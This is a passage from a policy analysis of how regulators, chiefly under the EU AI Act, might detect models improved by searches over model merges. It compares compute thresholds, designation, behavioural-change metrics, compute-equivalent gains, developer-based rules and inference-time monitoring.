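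Merging searches should be easy to re-run. An auditor with the parent models, the recipes and the test questions can rebuild any candidate in a few operations per weight and test it again. Checking 10 candidates out of 1,000 would take about 1 percent of the original search's compute. If the developer also saved the algorithm's random seed, the auditor could confirm that each batch of recipes followed from the earlier scores. The log would then show how many tests the developer declared and whether the search was adaptive, both of which Erben and colleagues' rule requires. Scores might vary slightly between runs if the candidates sampled their answers at random.

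*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for trusting such a declaration. Running the declared work must produce the claimed results, and it must be impractical to create a convincing declaration without doing the work. A re-run tests the first condition but can't reveal another search that the developer left out of the log, so the records must also account for the rest of the chips' time. Another safeguard in the paper would require any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. For a merged candidate, this history could list its parents and its recipe, so a large search would leave thousands of related entries.

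No law described earlier requires this level of accounting. Until one does, regulators may learn more from people inside the companies. An employee who worked on a search would know its purpose, which no chip record would show. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at both AI developers and cloud companies, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of its rules.

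### Comparing performance with declared compute

Regulators could also use scaling laws to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark results. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. Regulators would not need access to chips or training data, and the method could draw attention to a successful search under any counting rule.

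However, an unusually high score has many possible causes. Even if OpenAI had reported every operation, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 would look suspicious to anyone who expected a little more compute to bring a small improvement. Better data or a more efficient architecture could have a similar effect. The comparison gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it can't show whether any compute went unreported, or how much.

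It would also miss many searches. Compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks better than its performance on any single task, so a regulator would have to compare averages. But merging searches usually target a few skills, and the Sakana and Cohere experiments showed that their gains may not carry over to other tests. In a broad average, such gains could be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

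## What could identify a model made more capable by search if the threshold does not?

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to test the finished model. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission act on test results without knowing how much compute a developer used, but there is no official performance cut-off. Others have proposed converting improvements into an equivalent amount of training compute, regulating developers according to their spending, or regulating the compute used when a model runs. None of these three approaches would reliably find a small group that improves open models by merging them.

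### Designation under the EU AI Act

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In its guidelines, the European Commission says the provider's duties begin as soon as a model meets this condition.

Suppose a company merges several versions of its own model into one that has cumulative compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP but performs as well as the best models available. On the Commission's reading, the systemic-risk duties apply immediately, although the model is below the threshold. Yet the company doesn't have to notify the Commission, because that duty applies only when a company's model crosses the threshold or when it makes a large enough modification to someone else's model that already has high-impact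 capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks as a trigger through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but had not done so when it issued the guidelines in July 2025. Without an official test, the company has to judge for itself whether its model is among the most advanced.

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model without relying on the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes the panel as a group of 60 independent experts whose work includes model classification. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the decision as an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII, so the Commission does not need a compute figure.

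The first four criteria, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces them, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A search over merges barely affects any of these. If the parents share an architecture, the merged model has the same number of parameters as each parent, and the search adds no training data. The annex's later criteria are more useful here. They cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and individual users. User counts can still be too low, because people can download an open model and run it without registering with its maker. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act, according to its *Article 52* page, so it could add a criterion for merged models.

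The main objection to designation is that someone must first notice the model. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then an open model may have been circulating for months. The system is also new. The Scientific Panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation so far.

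The panel doesn't need the developer's records to assess a public model for designation, because anyone can test it. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally. That includes models the Commission treats as placed on the market because their internal use is essential to a product or service offered to others.

Designation also places duties on a provider, and an outsider who merges downloaded models may not count as one under the one-third criterion. A designation may not last, either. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it. The level that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve, so a merge that qualifies this year may not qualify later.

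### Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed

The Commission needs a test of capability to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A separate test of how much a model has changed could help to decide whether a modified model is a new model, for which someone has to take responsibility. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to measure change. It belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the study by Erben and colleagues.

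Their preferred method compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests both models on tasks of known difficulty and gives each model a level in each of the four domains that *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* describes. The evaluator then adds up the sizes of the differences between the two profiles, counting gains and losses alike. The levels below are invented.

| Domain | Original | Merged model | Difference |
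|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this total to the largest single difference, here 0.9, because it includes every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. If four people in turn each modify a model by 0.3 in the same direction, the last version is 1.2 away from the original. A regulator who compared each version only with the previous one could miss the total change.

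The total does not show whether the model improved, because a merge that lost 0.9 in quantitative reasoning would have the same total as the one in the table. Failed merges are common, so a regulator looking for models made more capable by search would have to count only the gains, which add up to 1.0 in this example.

The second method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, adjusts for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

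CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but a simpler one uses only the final answers. Suppose the original model answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly and the merged model answers 70 percent correctly. By chance, both would be right on 42 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 4 percent, so the expected agreement is 46 percent. If they give the same answer to 82 percent, CAPA is (0.82 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.67.

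The two methods can disagree. If a merged model answers easy questions exactly as before but solves many harder ones, its capability level may rise much higher while most of its answers stay the same. Its answers may also change while it still gets the same share of questions right at each level of difficulty.

Neither method has a cut-off. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of one to policymakers, who would need data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible cut-off. In the examples, the merge would count as a new model under a profile cut-off of 1.0 but not under one of 1.5.

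For merged models, the choice of method may matter as much as the cut-off. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth, but they say profiles are unsuitable for an alteration that only improves a few specific tasks. Searches over merges often target such tasks. If the test questions were all in English, for example, the winning Sakana merge might show no gain over WizardMath, the parent model that is strong at mathematics in English. A regulator can apply CAPA to a chosen domain, but has to know in advance which domain to choose.

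The framework would also apply mainly to merges made by someone other than the original provider, because the Commission already treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. For those merges, a behavioural test would be more suitable than the one-third criterion, because it would measure the change in behaviour regardless of how little compute the merge used. It would still not settle which parent model counts as the original.

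Testing every modified model would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest looking for measures that are easier to obtain and that predict the change in behaviour, such as the amount of compute, the amount of data or the strength of the alteration. A researcher would apply one technique to several models at different strengths, measure the change in each model's capability profile, and set a limit on the easier measure if it predicts that change well. Their list of alterations does not include merging, but they say it is not exhaustive. For merging, compute would probably predict little, because good and bad recipes use the same amount of it. The distance between the merged weights and each parent's might work better. The 10,506 merges that Wang and colleagues built would be a useful starting point for such a study, although the team measured loss and not capability profiles.

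Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a broader objection to any rule triggered by test results. They argue that it discourages developers from investigating dangerous properties, since finding one would bring legal duties. A developer running a search has to run some tests, because the algorithm needs scores. But scores from a search for better mathematics don't show whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, which the developer would have to test separately. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a fixed set of tests or running its own.

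Tests also come late, because a merge can be tested only after it is built. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to train it, and prepare for the risks. The delay may matter less for merging than for training, since building a merge takes seconds and a developer can test it before release. But if a threshold is the first filter for deciding which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose, a searched model that stays below it might never be tested.

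### Converting a gain into training compute

A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute. To calculate it, a researcher trains similar models with different amounts of compute and plots their scores on a test. If search raises the score of a model trained with C FLOP to that of an ordinary model trained with C′ FLOP, the gain is C′ / C. A regulator could multiply the model's actual compute by the gain and compare the result with the threshold.

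Heim and Koessler cite a 5- to 20-fold range for post-training enhancements, but it comes from 2023 sources, before developers began training models to reason at length. In an October 2024 lecture cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. This does not update the earlier range, because it was a claim in a talk about models that think for longer before answering. Neither figure is an estimate for merging.

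A factor measured on one test is also a poor guide to the factor on another. The table uses invented results for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and assumes that each test score rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Test | Points gained from ten times the compute | Points gained from the search | Compute-equivalent gain | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
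|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Coding | 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Conversation | 10 | −1 | 0.8 | 4.0 × 10^24 |

The model is over the EU threshold when judged by the mathematics test and below it when judged by the other two. The search gained four points in both mathematics and coding, but matching that gain through ordinary scaling would take more compute in mathematics, where scaling helps less. The factor would be the same on every test only if search improved all skills in the same proportions as additional training does, which is unlikely when the search rewards a few skills.

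Merging adds the problem of choosing a baseline, because the Sakana model's factor would depend on which parent it was compared with. Calculating any such factor also requires a series of comparable models, which may not exist.

An average over many tests would be more stable, but it would also hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. Heim and Koessler discuss a related measure, effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and they want an initial filter to be easy to measure early.

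A regulator could avoid measuring individual models by lowering the threshold for all of them. To allow for a 20-fold gain, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, training at that level costs about $350,000, so the rule would cover many small developers whose models had gained nothing from search. A compute-equivalent gain is more useful as evidence in a designation decision, where the Commission can consider which skill improved and how the developer measured it.

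### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply duties to companies instead of individual models. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also suggest variants that use compute spending alone, or a combination of spending and training compute. California's SB 53 already does this in part. It reserves some duties for developers with high revenue, but only if they have trained a frontier model.

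A company's spending on search would count toward its total, including spending on rejected candidates, evolution strategies and compute used by AI agents. A company with ten models would not have to divide its experiments among them, which avoids most of the accounting problems that arise even under whole-project rules.

A company that only merges models could still argue that its spending falls outside the sample definition, which covers activities intended to "develop or train" advanced models on extensive and diverse datasets. A search over merges develops a model but doesn't train anything on such a dataset. This hardly matters for a large laboratory, because its other research spending would exceed the limit anyway.

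Reporting duties could also be tied to new capabilities instead of new models, which could suit search better. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers can create models by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding existing ones, which makes it hard to define when a model is new. They suggest that covered developers regularly report major new capabilities of any model they are training, storing or using. Between reports, a developer might have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it calls the result a release, an update or a new system. Under this rule, a developer would have to report a merge that greatly improved a model, even if the model's weights had hardly changed.

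Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields. Banking rules take common control into account, for instance, and labour law can treat related companies as a single enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts to evade the rule to be obvious, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

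A more serious objection is that the rule misses capable models from smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's price, the computation in the Sakana search over mixing weights would have cost about $3. The real cost was certainly higher, because chips run many small tests inefficiently, but it was far below $1 billion. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, a $1 billion limit on compute spending would also have missed some established companies, covering OpenAI but not MiniMax or Z.ai.

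Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, and that society should protect critical infrastructure against misuse. This is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it does not help identify a small group whose merge of open models turns out unusually well. Lowering the spending threshold far enough to include that group would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies.

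### Rules on running a model

Ansari examines rules that would apply when a model is in use. He describes 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, ranging from controls on what an AI agent can do while it runs to checks on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He rates the technology behind 15 of them as already in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, and he considers each mechanism's resistance to an adversary separately. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with him on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

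These rules are best suited to improvements that require extra compute every time someone uses the model. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. A company offering the capability this way would use an unusually large amount of compute per answer, which a rule could measure or limit.

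A merged model usually takes no more compute to run than one of its parents, so the compute it uses would not make it stand out. A limit on compute per answer would apply equally to the best and worst of 1,000 candidates. Monitoring could still reveal what the model does for its users. If a platform saw a model carrying out cyberattacks that its parents could not, the platform could investigate without knowing that search had produced the improvement.

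A rule that counted all forward passes would include the search, but the search would be hard to notice among ordinary use. A company that serves a 70-billion-weight model and processes a billion tokens a day uses 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP daily. The Sakana search over mixing weights used about as much compute as 41 minutes of that service.

Most of these mechanisms depend on a company controlling users' access to the model, which is their main weakness. Ansari bases his ratings on large commercial providers and treats models running on people's own machines as a limit on the mechanisms' coverage. He finds that none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model's weights. Merging changes the weights too, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

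Controls outside the model can still work after such changes. A cloud platform can check who its customers are, restrict an agent's access to tools or suspend an account, whatever weights the customer has uploaded. Ansari notes that identity checks are harder for inference than for training, because platforms handle huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run. These controls could limit the harm from a merged model on a large platform even if nobody had classified it as highly capable, but they would not affect someone who downloads the model and runs it at home.
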